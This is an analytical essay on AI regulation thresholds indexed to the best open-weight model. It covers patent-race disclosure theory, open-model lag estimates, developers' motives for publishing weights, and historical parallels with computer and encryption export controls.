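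Parchomovsky illustrated this with a dice game. Two firms pay $1 for each roll of a die that shows either 1 or 4 with equal probability, and each can roll twice. A firm needs to be at least six points ahead of the prior art to get a patent worth $20. A firm with a total of 8 can therefore get one, unless its rival has a total of 5 and publishes it, in which case they share the market and earn $8 each. Allowing firms to publish reduces the chance that either gets a patent from 44 per cent to 19 per cent. It also raises average spending on research from $3.00 to $3.50, because a firm that has fallen behind keeps rolling in the hope of spoiling its rival's patent.

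Lichtman, Baker and Kraus (2000), in *Strategic Disclosure in the Patent System*, doubted that firms that are behind would do this often. Such a firm destroys part of a patent that it might still win itself. In their model it publishes only if

*v* > *p*(1 − α)*x*,

where *v* is what it can earn from the part of the market that publication keeps open to everyone, *p* is its chance of overtaking the leader, *x* is the value of the patent, and α is the share of that value that survives publication. A firm with a real chance of winning should keep quiet. American law at the time also gave the first inventor a year to apply after a rival's publication, which blunted the threat. (The United States has since moved to a system that favours the first to file.)

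They thought it more likely that the leader would publish to discourage the others. In one of their examples, each firm must spend 35 to stay in a race for a patent worth 100. The leader has a 60 per cent chance of winning and the other firm 40 per cent, so both continue, and the leader expects to make 25. The leader then publishes some of its results, which lowers the value of the patent to 70 and raises the other firm's chance to 45 per cent. The other firm's expected winnings are now 31.5, less than the 35 it must spend, so it gives up, and the leader expects to make 35.

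Later models added reasons to publish. Baker and Mezzetti (2005), in *Disclosure as a Strategy in the Patent Race*, showed that even a firm that wants a patent may gain from making one harder to get, because this extends the race. Bar (2006), in *Defensive Publications in an R&D Race*, found that firms publish when they are behind and a rival is close to winning, and that patient firms publish more. Publication sets both firms back but gives the one behind time to catch up. A firm may also publish to protect the profits it earns from an earlier patent.

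Applied to AI, these models suggest that a firm with little chance of leading the market is the most likely to give away a strong model, because it has the least exclusive revenue to lose. They also suggest that a leader might publish a model to make training a similar one less worthwhile for others. Both would be reasons to publish even without an open-indexed threshold, so they belong in *G*.

The analogy with patents fails on the most important point, which is how publishing affects rivals. A firm can publish research that raises the bar for patents and so deny a competitor something valuable. A firm that releases a model to raise an open-indexed threshold instead relieves its competitors of a regulatory burden, and the release can hurt them only by reducing their sales. Patent law therefore encourages firms to publish as an attack, whereas an open-indexed threshold encourages each firm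 to wait for another to release a model.

Lichtman and colleagues considered whether a firm might threaten to publish, then accept a favourable licence in return for not publishing. They thought that free-riding, competition law and disagreements over value would often prevent such deals. Bargaining under an open-indexed threshold would also differ, because firms with covered models might pay a developer to publish. A leader that stood to lose customers might pay the same developer not to publish, which would raise similar problems with competition law.

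Publishing to block a patent also costs less than publishing a model to lift the threshold. An inventor can often block a patent on a 10 per cent improvement by publishing a 5 per cent one, because a patent requires a substantial advance over what is already public. An AI developer has to publish something better than the model it wants to exempt, unless the rule contains a margin or counts compute. A research paper also costs little to give away compared with the weights of a model that may have taken months to train.

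There is some evidence that firms change what they publish when the law changes the value of secrecy or ownership. A study whose abstract Sokol posted on a competition-policy website found that stronger antitrust enforcement led IBM to publish more inventions defensively, including good ones. IBM earned less from these than from patents, but enforcement had made the returns on patents uncertain. However, the pressure on IBM concerned its main business, and saving $20 million on an ageing model would give an AI company much less reason to change its plans.

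## Who raises the open frontier, and for what reasons

Since January 2025, Chinese developers have published nearly every model that raised the open frontier. A higher threshold would not free most of them from any obligations, so they are unlikely to have published in order to raise it. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, which also have closed models, have released weights in the same period, but none of their releases clearly beat the best open model at the time.

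### Who has held the lead

Meta led at first. The research firm SemiAnalysis describes Meta's Llama 2 70B, from 2023, as the first open model that approached the frontier. DeepSeek took the lead with R1 in January 2025. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a Harvard guest lecture, lists ten key open releases from R1 to August 2026, and only OpenAI's gpt-oss came from outside China. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) noted in November 2025 that a growing number of Chinese companies were reaching the open frontier.

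These are the main steps. The scores come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks.

| Weights published | Model | Developer | Epoch score |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | R1 | DeepSeek | – |
| May 2025 | R1-0528 | DeepSeek | 142.2 |
| July 2025 | Qwen3-235B (July version) | Alibaba | 145.8 |
| December 2025 | V3.2 | DeepSeek | 146.5 |
| January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | 148.2 |
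| April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | 151.6 |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.AI | – |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot | – |
| November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | – |

The later rows use other evidence. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged GLM-5.2 "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" at its release. Kimi K3 then seems to have overtaken it, since on Artificial Analysis's indexes GLM-5.2 roughly matched GPT-5.4 and Kimi K3 matched the newer GPT-5.5.

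A different index would give a slightly different list. Most of the steps are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, and some measures would add DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026. But few open models raise the frontier on any measure. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a personal web page, tracks 324 open models and counts 23 that beat every earlier one.

### How far open models trail

Epoch AI's estimate of four months, quoted earlier, is an average over the days from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, its researchers took the best open model and found the latest date on which no available model was significantly better. They re-estimated all the scores many times from resampled test results and counted the open model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the comparisons, which is a lenient standard. When they instead required the open model's best-estimate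 score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch study found an average lag of three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

CAISI gets longer lags. Its method comes from school testing, where examiners estimate the ability of pupils and the difficulty of questions together. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance of success is

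σ(θ − δ),

where σ is a function that turns the difference into a probability. The chance is 50 per cent when the two are equal. CAISI fits these numbers to the results of many models and gives equal weight to each field it tests.

CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and gave it a score of 800, compared with 1,260 for GPT-5.5. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. DeepSeek's model was roughly level with GPT-5, then eight months old. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, the model looked level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then two months old.

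Raschka counted the days from a closed model's launch to the release of equally good open weights, and found a lag of 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo.

| Open model | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's suite, partly private | 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's own selection | 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 2.2 months |
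| GLM-5.2 | CAISI's suite | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 3.4 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. Developers can tune a model for a public benchmark but not for one they have never seen. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and put open models about 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. CAISI found a similar pattern for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which got 90 per cent on a well-known public science test, against 91 for Opus 4.6. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language, it got 44 per cent, against 60 for Opus 4.6.

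The problem with private tests is that outsiders cannot check them. Amazon (2026) reported twelve comparisons between Ergo and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Kimi won eight of the nine on public benchmarks, while Ergo won all three on Amazon's internal tests. Kimi may be over-tuned to public benchmarks, or Amazon's tests may suit its own model.

This disagreement would affect where a threshold based on the best open-weight model falls. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro would have put the threshold near GPT-5, while DeepSeek's own results would have put it near Opus 4.6. On Epoch's scores, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all fall between those two models. The duties that apply to all three would have continued under CAISI's results and ended under DeepSeek's.

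How far open models trail also depends on the date of measurement. An open model's lag grows by a day every day until a better one is published, which is why Kimi K3.1 Pro went from 64 days behind to 93 without changing. The gap in scores jumps whenever a closed developer launches a new model. Mozilla found the best open model 3 points behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index on 1 September 2026. By 4 December the gap was 11 or 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Artificial Analysis changes its tests between versions of the index, so the two figures may not be on the same scale.

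The lag also varies by field, though not in a consistent direction. CAISI put GLM-5.2 six months behind in general but only four months behind at hacking. Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind at hacking, compared with its four-month average for general ability. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put recent open models four to seven months behind at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. Mozilla estimated a lag of 4.4 months from the evaluator METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete.

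Two to eight months is therefore a fair range for 2026. The low end comes mostly from public benchmarks measured on release day, when open models compare most favorably. A regulator worried about dangerous abilities should probably plan for the middle of the range or higher.

### Why developers publish

Moonshot's reasons seem to be mainly commercial. It published Kimi K3.1 Pro under the heading "Advancing Open Intelligence" (Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*), but it also sells chat, coding and office products that run on its models, and sells programmers access to the models. Free weights advertise these products and services. Z.AI is similar. According to CAISI, it had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, but its market value rose from $7 billion when it went public in January 2026 to $65 billion in July. Such a company gives up little revenue by publishing its weights, and may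 gain more from investors impressed by the model.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company publishes its work because secrecy gives only a temporary advantage in a fast-moving field, and because publishing earns respect and helps attract talented staff.

Alibaba releases the weights of some models and sells access to others. It released the weights of Qwen3-235B in July 2025, but two months later it offered the larger Qwen3-Max only as a service. Its cloud business also earns money from running the open-weight models.

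Meta once described open models as a way to "control our own destiny", meaning that it would not depend on a rival's technology. By August 2025, AI Frontiers reported, it had delayed its largest open model and was citing "novel safety concerns" as a reason to withhold its most capable ones. It returned to open weights on 15 October 2026 with Muse Spark Open, which it announced in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Meta said that the model had received extra safety training and met the thresholds of its internal risk framework (Chen, 2026, *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*). It kept a stronger model, Muse Wonder, closed (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*).

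In March 2025, OpenAI promised an open model. AI Frontiers attributes American firms' renewed interest in open models to the success of DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, and notes that OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because it was weaker than the best closed models. Amazon says it published Ergo because customers want control, either to run a model on their own hardware or to adapt it with their own data.

As a chip maker, Nvidia has the clearest reason to want strong open models, but it has not yet produced one that could raise the threshold. In Amazon's comparison, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra solved 3.7 per cent of the tasks on a coding benchmark, compared with 77.9 per cent for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

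### Who has duties to escape

Commitment 6 of the EU Code is the only open-indexed threshold in use, so the firms that stand to gain are those that signed the Code and have closed models to protect. The first list of signatories, which the European Commission published in August 2025, included OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains Commitment 6. Meta refused to sign, and neither Nvidia nor any of the Chinese developers above was on the list.

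DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI also publish the weights of their leading models, so they have few closed models that a higher threshold would exempt. Alibaba is a partial exception because Qwen3-Max is closed. Epoch AI estimates, with low confidence, that the model took 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations to train, enough for the AI Act to presume systemic risk if Alibaba offers it in Europe. But a developer that has not signed the Code cannot simply rely on the Code's exemption.

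OpenAI and Amazon are therefore the only two publishers discussed here that clearly had a duty they could lift by raising the open frontier. American state law gives them no further reason to raise it, because California's SB 53 uses a fixed threshold.

### What threshold-lifting would look like

If firms were publishing open models to lift the threshold, each release would probably beat the best existing open model by enough to exempt a particular closed product from the duty, but stay well below the firm's flagship. The releases would also tend to come from firms with several closed models under the duty, shortly before a rule takes effect or the firm launches a new product, which is when the duty starts to cost money.

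A released model's capability is weak evidence of why its developer released it. In the table of leading models, each new leader with an Epoch score beat the previous one by less than four points. Competition explains these small margins just as well as a regulatory motive does, because a developer that wants attention also has to beat the current leader and seldom has a model that is far ahead of it. American firms also publish models below their flagships to protect their sales and avoid unfamiliar risks.

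The US export rule cannot provide a test, because nobody could have raised its threshold above the floor of 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI estimates that training the leading open models of 2025 took between 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ operations, at most about a twentieth of the floor. Even GPT-5, speculatively estimated at 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, would not have raised the threshold if OpenAI had released its weights.

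The EU Code is a better test. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026.

| Release | Nearest legal date | Raised the open frontier? | Duty to lift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 20 January 2025 | 7 days after the US rule took effect | Yes | No |
| Qwen3-235B, 25 July 2025 | 8 days before the EU duties began | Yes | Probably not |
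| gpt-oss-120b, 5 August 2025 | 3 days after the EU duties began | Probably not | Yes |
| Kimi K3, 27 July 2026 | 6 days before EU enforcement began | Yes | No |
| Muse Spark Open, 15 October 2026 | None close | No | No |
| Ergo, 1 December 2026 | 12 days after the reported repeal of the US rule took effect | Probably not | Yes |

### The two releases that could fit

The timing of gpt-oss fits the hypothesis best. OpenAI, which had already signed the Code, released it three days after the duties began and two days before launching GPT-5 and two smaller closed models, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano. A firm that wanted to exempt its small models from the duties might well publish an open model then.

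But gpt-oss was too weak to lift the threshold above even OpenAI's small GPT-5 models. It scores 140.8 on Epoch's index, slightly below GPT-5 nano at 141.0 and further below GPT-5 mini at 145.6. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, at 145.8, had already exceeded both scores on 25 July. If the AI Office had used this index, both small models would have been below the threshold before OpenAI launched them. The margins of error overlap, so the order is not certain, but a firm that wanted to lift the threshold would be unlikely to have released such a weak model. OpenAI had also announced its plan for an open model more than three months before the Commission published the final Code.

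Amazon's release is harder to judge, because Commitment 6 does not specify a test. On Raschka's figures, Ergo trails Kimi K3.1 Pro and so does not raise the threshold. On Amazon's internal software test, Ergo is the best open model, with 65.4 against Kimi's 58.6, and Amazon could argue that it set a new threshold. Even then, Ergo would not free any of the closed models that Amazon tested. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 already scored below Kimi, and the newer ones scored well above Ergo. Amazon did not include its own closed models in the comparison, so one of those could in principle score between Kimi and Ergo.

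Meta's release meets neither criterion. Muse Spark Open does worse than GLM-5.3, which Z.AI had published in August, on all twelve tests in Amazon's results, and Meta had not signed the Code.

### What a coincidence of dates can show

Anyone judging by release dates alone would have picked out the wrong firms. The nine leading models in the first table came out about 82 days apart on average. If their timing were random, there would be a 29 per cent chance that at least one came out within two weeks of any given date. Models came out that close to all three regulatory dates (the start of the US rule, the start of the EU duties and the start of EU enforcement), which would happen only about 2 per cent of the time if the timing were random.

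DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot had little or nothing to gain, so this shows how easily a pattern can appear when someone picks the dates after seeing the releases. It would look like strong evidence if they had stood to gain. Moonshot even published the first Kimi K2 one day after the Commission published the Code.

Suspicious timing can therefore justify a closer look at a firm that published a new leading model when the release could remove one of its duties, but timing cannot show why the firm published. Better evidence of motive would be an internal document, or a claim to the AI Office that the firm's own open release had made a closed model exempt. It would also look suspicious if the firm cut that closed model's security within weeks of the release.

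No developer is known to have admitted, in a company filing or a public comment on the export rule, that it published weights to raise a threshold, and no named firm is known to have been accused of doing so. This is only modestly reassuring, because Commerce dropped the export rule before anyone had to comply, the EU's enforcement powers are four months old, and a firm with this motive could truthfully give another reason for the same release.

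### Why regulated firms would rather wait

For now, a regulated firm that wanted to raise a worldwide threshold would have to release a better open-weight model than Moonshot's. That model would be close to the firm's best current product, and the payoff condition would almost never hold for it.

The firm can instead wait for Chinese developers to raise the open frontier. It can sell its closed model in the meantime and pay to comply with the duty until an open model overtakes it. It does not need to delay the launch, which the earlier figures showed to be too expensive for any important product. If the next leading Chinese release would exempt the model anyway, publishing an open model first would bring the exemption forward by at most 82 days, based on the average gap between releases. At the earlier figure of $20 million a year, that would save about $4.5 million.

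Firms also get some warning before the open frontier rises. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to release its weights by 27 July (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). It did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro, unveiling it on 23 October and promising to publish the weights on 4 November (Franzen, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, 2026). A competitor could test the hosted version and find out roughly twelve days ahead which of its own models would become exempt. For a minor product, waiting twelve days to avoid an expensive pre-launch test could easily be worthwhile.

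This makes releases that raise the threshold less dangerous than they seem, but it also means that a handful of companies in China determine how long American and European duties last. These companies can raise the threshold without intending to, and they have no reason to consider what the duties were protecting.

If a rule counted only American releases, Amazon, which has closed models of its own, would have set the threshold with Ergo. The same would happen under a worldwide rule if the leading Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models, as Alibaba already has with its Max series. American firms would then have a lower score to beat, but they could not rely on anyone else to raise the threshold.

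## What happened when export controls on computers and encryption followed the market

Thresholds that follow the best open-weight model are too new to have much of a record, but the United States relaxed two older export controls as the products they covered became widely available. Through the 1990s, officials kept raising the speed above which a computer needed an export licence, because faster machines kept spreading. In the same years, programmers and companies published encryption software partly to free it from export controls.

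### The speed limit for computers

In 1984 the United States and Japan, which made nearly all the world's supercomputers, agreed to coordinate their exports. For seven years they controlled a list of the ten or so fastest machines, so the threshold in effect followed the overall frontier. In 1991 they replaced the list with a numerical performance threshold, according to *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study commissioned by the Commerce and Defense departments.

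The number was in MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second. An exporter calculated it from the hardware alone, without running a program, using three things: how fast the machine could do each kind of calculation, the length of the numbers it handled, and, to a lesser extent, how quickly data moved inside it. Like a count of training operations, the figure was easy to calculate but only loosely related to what the machine could do.

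The first export-control threshold for computers was 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). By 2004, an ordinary new desktop ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report to Congress (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006).

### The level that nobody could control

Goodman and his co-authors argued that export controls on computers made sense only if three things were true. Some important military work had to need fast computers, hostile countries had to be capable of doing that work, and governments had to be able to control the machines. From the last condition they derived the lowest threshold worth enforcing:

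lowest useful threshold = the higher of *U* and *D*,

where *U* is the speed of the fastest computer that governments cannot keep from spreading, and *D* is the speed of the fastest one that the countries of concern already have.

An open-indexed threshold has much the same form, with the best downloadable model in place of *U*. But setting *U* required judgement. The Stanford team considered a machine's size and price, how many the maker had sold and through whom, and how easily a buyer could upgrade it. They assumed that a computer was beyond control about two years after it went on sale. There is much less room for dispute about whether a model is beyond control once its weights are published.

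Goodman and colleagues put the uncontrollable level at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995. They expected it to reach 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. They also set an upper limit for the threshold, based on the computing power that military work required. One group of weapons-design tasks began at about 7,000 MTOPS and a group of battlefield tasks at about 10,000, so a threshold above those levels would release computers useful for that work. This left a narrow range for the threshold in 1995, which the rising uncontrollable level was about to close.

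They wanted a review at least once a year. In their experience, the government put reviews off until industry had built up "a great deal of contentious pressure". An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had already called fixed supercomputer thresholds obsolete and suggested indexing them, but officials went on changing them by hand.

### Seven increases in eight years

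The first two rows give the general definition of a supercomputer. The other rows give the speed above which a buyer in a country such as China or Russia needed a licence.

| Announced | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) | What lay behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | 195 | Pressure from manufacturers; new agreement with Japan |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 | Clinton's export drive; talks with Japan |
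| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 | The Stanford study |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500, from January 2000 | Faster Pentium machines expected in 2000 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500, from August 2000 | Faster chips; industry lobbying |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | "Rapid" technological change |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | Clinton's view that the controls no longer had a meaningful standard |
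| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | A letter from an industry coalition |

The export control threshold for computers rose nearly a thousandfold between the start of 1994 and the start of 2002, doubling about every ten months. In December 2003 the Commerce Department raised the general control level from 28,000 to 190,000 millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), according to its *High Performance Computer Update* (2003). The higher figure had previously applied as an exception to the licence requirement. In 2006 the department replaced MTOPS with a new unit, the weighted teraflop, and the limit of 190,000 MTOPS became 0.75 weighted teraflops.

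Manufacturers asked for most of these changes. When Bill Clinton visited the computer maker Silicon Graphics in early 1993, an employee challenged him to lift the limit because the company's workstations now exceeded it. That September his administration proposed raising the limit from 195 to 2,000, and industry leaders praised the decision, according to HPC Select News' *Clinton Dramatically Raises Export Standard for Supers* (1993). Japan would agree only to 1,500.

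The trade association CCIA (2000) said it had urged the increase announced early that year, and called it "a temporary reprieve". It had used the same phrase about the increase of July 1999. Each increase helped until the next generation of chips arrived, when lobbying began again.

By 2000, computer companies had formed the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports. Its co-chair, Hoydysh (2000), told the Senate that its members included Apple, Dell, IBM, Intel and Unisys. In August 2001 the coalition wrote to the Commerce Department to ask for a higher limit, and it got one five months later. The officials who had prepared the change told GAO that the letter had prompted it. But Commerce said the letter was not the only cause, since most of the countries that coordinate such controls wanted to drop them for computers altogether.

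### Forecasts in place of sales

GAO reviewed these decisions repeatedly and found fault each time. Its *Export Controls* (1998) found that the Stanford team had no empirical evidence that computers of 4,000 to 7,000 MTOPS could not be controlled, and that nobody in the government had analysed what hostile countries would do with them. After the 1996 increase, computer export licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. Seventeen computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory.

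In 1997 Congress required the President to justify each change by reporting on the foreign supply of such computers, their military uses and the effect of those uses on national security. Some changes could take effect only after six months.

A six-month wait gives officials a reason to set limits ahead of the market. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) reported that the limits announced that July, 6,500 and 12,300 MTOPS, were close to Intel's estimates of 6,250 and 12,251 for machines with four and eight Pentium processors, which it expected to be on the market a year later. Johnson (2000) told the Senate in his GAO testimony, also titled *Export Controls*, that the administration had relied on what manufacturers said they would mass-produce next instead of on actual sales. It had also never defined "widely available".

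The administration justified raising the threshold to 190,000 MTOPS by predicting that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips would be widely available in early 2002, and it named ten companies that would make them. The prediction was wrong. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that GAO staff contacted all ten companies and found only one that made such a server. It was Unisys, whose director of government affairs co-chaired the coalition that had written the letter. Some of the others had no plans to build one.

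GAO's second complaint seems to conflict with its first. Its *Export Controls* (2000) called the whole system ineffective because anyone could link many uncontrolled computers into a cluster. Such clusters had reached 70,000 MTOPS when the limit for a single machine was 28,000. The State Department later defended the 2002 increase by arguing that the limit protected nothing if buyers could build the equivalent.

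GAO replied that clusters were slower for some work and hard to run, and that a higher limit let hostile countries avoid these difficulties by buying a finished machine. Defense Department officials disagreed about how much the difficulties mattered, and nobody settled the dispute by measuring. It is the same dispute as the one over whether a criminal can easily switch from a closed AI model to an open one. The dispute mattered because computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS could meet 98 per cent of the Defense Department's computing needs.

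### What "foreign availability" required

American law already had a formal way to remove ineffective export controls. Under the Export Administration Act of 1979, the Commerce Department assessed whether an item had foreign availability, meaning that countries subject to the controls could get it from outside the United States without restriction, in sufficient quantity and comparable quality, so that the American control was ineffective. Even if an item met this test, Johnson explained, the President could keep the control by finding that removing it would harm national security or foreign policy.

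The test sometimes led the Commerce Department to lift controls, as it did in July 1989 for a common class of personal computer, over the Defense Department's objections. But none of the threshold increases for high-performance computers that GAO reviewed appears to have rested on a formal finding. In 2002 Commerce officials told GAO that they had not done a study because industry had made its case informally and the department lacked the resources. Makers of semiconductor equipment showed the department that foreign competitors were already selling to controlled destinations, but it still rejected their case.

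The computer companies might well have failed a formal test. In 1998 GAO concluded that machines above 2,000 MTOPS were not readily available to countries such as China and Russia from foreign sources without restrictions. It found that American firms' subsidiaries dominated the overseas market and had to obey American controls. Two of three Japanese competitors said they had sold nothing to such countries. Japan, Germany and Britain also had controls similar to America's.

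The threshold rose anyway because officials based it on the "uncontrollable" level rather than on foreign availability. Foreign availability counts only what other countries supply, so an American company cannot create it through its own sales. The "uncontrollable" level counted everything on the market, including American chips, which the government mostly let companies export, so Intel could raise the limit on large computers by selling small ones.

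An open-indexed threshold resembles the "uncontrollable" level if it counts every developer's releases.

### Apple's supercomputer

If any firm had released a product in order to raise the threshold, the Power Mac G4 would be the most likely example. When Apple launched this desktop computer in late August 1999, Steve Jobs announced that it was "so fast that it is classified as a supercomputer" and that Apple could not export it to more than 50 countries. Freethink's *When the Mac was a “munition”* describes a television advertisement that showed the computer surrounded by tanks. Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban* reports that unrestricted exports resumed after the government raised its limit in January 2000.

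The dates do not fit a campaign to change the rule. Clinton (1999), in *Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting a Report on Actions*, told Congress of the new 6,500 level on 23 July, five weeks before the launch. By then, only the six-month wait was keeping the new level from taking effect.

The "ban" was also narrower than the advertisement implied. GAO published manufacturers' figures that put the slowest G4 chip at 2,469 MTOPS, above the 2,000 limit for military buyers but far below the 12,300 limit for civilians. Apple could have sold a G4 to a civilian in China by notifying the Commerce Department and waiting ten days, unless an agency objected.

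Mass-market products helped the industry argue against the limits, because restricting a desktop computer seemed absurd. But Apple built the G4 to sell it, and there is no sign that any company launched a computer to move the threshold. Companies didn't need to, because a coalition letter took almost no effort from each member, and a forecast of next year's chips could be enough to get the threshold moved.

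### Printing encryption software as a book

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the end of 1996 the State Department treated strong encryption software as a munition and required a licence to send it abroad. In 1994 the department let an engineer, Phil Karn, export a printed textbook that contained the source code (the text that programmers write) of several encryption programs, but refused to let him export a floppy disk with the same code on it.

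Phil Zimmermann's program PGP, which let ordinary people encrypt their email, leaked abroad soon after its release in 1991, and federal prosecutors investigated him for years before dropping the case in January 1996. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, printed so that a scanner could read it. Zimmermann's company did the same with a later version in 1997. Volunteers in Europe scanned more than 6,000 pages and put a working program on the internet. In 1998 Network Associates, which had bought the company, began selling abroad a version of PGP that a Swiss firm had built from the printed code.

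When the Commerce Department took over encryption controls at the end of 1996, it continued to allow the export of printed source code without a licence but require one for an electronic copy, even if somebody had already published the code.

Daniel Bernstein challenged that distinction in court. As a graduate student at Berkeley he had written an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish it electronically. He sued in 1995. A federal judge ruled that source code is speech under the First Amendment, and in May 1999 an appeals court panel agreed, by two votes to one, that the licensing system was unconstitutional. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing, so Bernstein never got a final ruling that the old controls were illegal.

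Under the new rules of January 2000, anyone could post encryption source code publicly after sending the government a copy or the web address, and companies could sell strong retail products to most foreign customers after a single technical review. The lawsuits were only part of the reason for the change. Software companies had complained for years that they were losing sales, and in 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries.

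This is a case of publishing to escape a control, and Network Associates had a commercial motive. But it supports only one of the three motives set out earlier, publishing an item to free that item. The PGP books did not directly free other companies' encryption products, which still needed licences. At most, they added to the foreign supply that the industry could cite. The 2025 AI export rule exempted published weights, so developers could avoid control in the same way.

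PGP's owner also risked less revenue by publishing than most AI developers would. Customers trust encryption more when experts can inspect the code, so publishing it helped sales. The company kept its copyright and could continue charging businesses, whereas a developer that publishes weights under a permissive licence lets competitors sell the same model.

### When the threshold moves by itself

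The export limit for computers rose seven times and never fell, although Congress added a requirement to give notice of sales. An AI threshold that follows the best open-weight model would also rise and not fall, probably faster.

Officials relaxed export controls on computers too late in the early 1990s, after workstation makers had waited years, and too soon in 2002, when they lifted controls on machines that hardly existed. An AI threshold that rises on the day somebody publishes a better open-weight model would avoid both mistakes, and a company could not raise it with an optimistic forecast.

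Computer makers lobbied for higher export limits because officials set them, and they could lobby together at little cost to each firm. If an AI threshold automatically follows the best open-weight model, lobbying has no effect once the measure is fixed. A firm that wants relief has to publish a better open-weight model or get someone else to. So the fact that no computer maker is known to have launched a product to raise the limit is weak evidence about what AI developers would do.

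An automatic threshold would also remove the duty to assess how each increase affects national security. The law required the President to make that assessment, and GAO found in 1999, 2000 and 2002 that he had not done so properly. But auditors could use the requirement to embarrass the administration, and in May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing it.

A recent proposal for chips keeps the index but leaves officials in charge of it. In August 2025 the chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) asked the Commerce Department to adopt a "rolling technical threshold". American companies could sell China AI chips that were at most slightly better than the best China makes in commercial quantities. Intelligence agencies would assess Chinese production every year, and officials would then set the limit and cap China's total computing power at a tenth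 of America's. A Chinese chip maker, unlike Nvidia, could raise the chip limit by selling more or better chips. But that would let in stronger American competition, so the Chinese company might prefer to hide how good its best chip was.

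## What the rule covers as the threshold rises

Officials chose each increase in the export limit for computers and could have stopped raising it. A threshold tied to the best open-weight model rises without any decision by officials, and it can't fall because nobody can recall published weights.

The threshold can fall if an open model's score turns out to have been too high, perhaps because its developer trained it on the test questions. Officials could then correct the score, and the duties on some closed models would return. But a firm might already have moved its exempt model to a less secure server, and restoring the duties would not recover weights stolen in the meantime.

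### The economists' ratchet

Economists use the term "ratchet effect" for something that works almost the opposite way. Soviet planners often raised a factory's target after a good year, so managers learned to produce less than they could. In 1980 Martin Weitzman worked out how much this weakens a bonus, in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*. In his model, a manager earns a bonus *b* for each unit produced above the target, and the planner raises the next target by a fraction λ of any excess. The extra unit earns *b* now but costs the manager some of the bonus in every later year. If the interest rate is *r*, its value to the manager is only

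*b* / (1 + λ/*r*).

With λ at one half and interest at 10 per cent, a bonus of $6 is worth $1.

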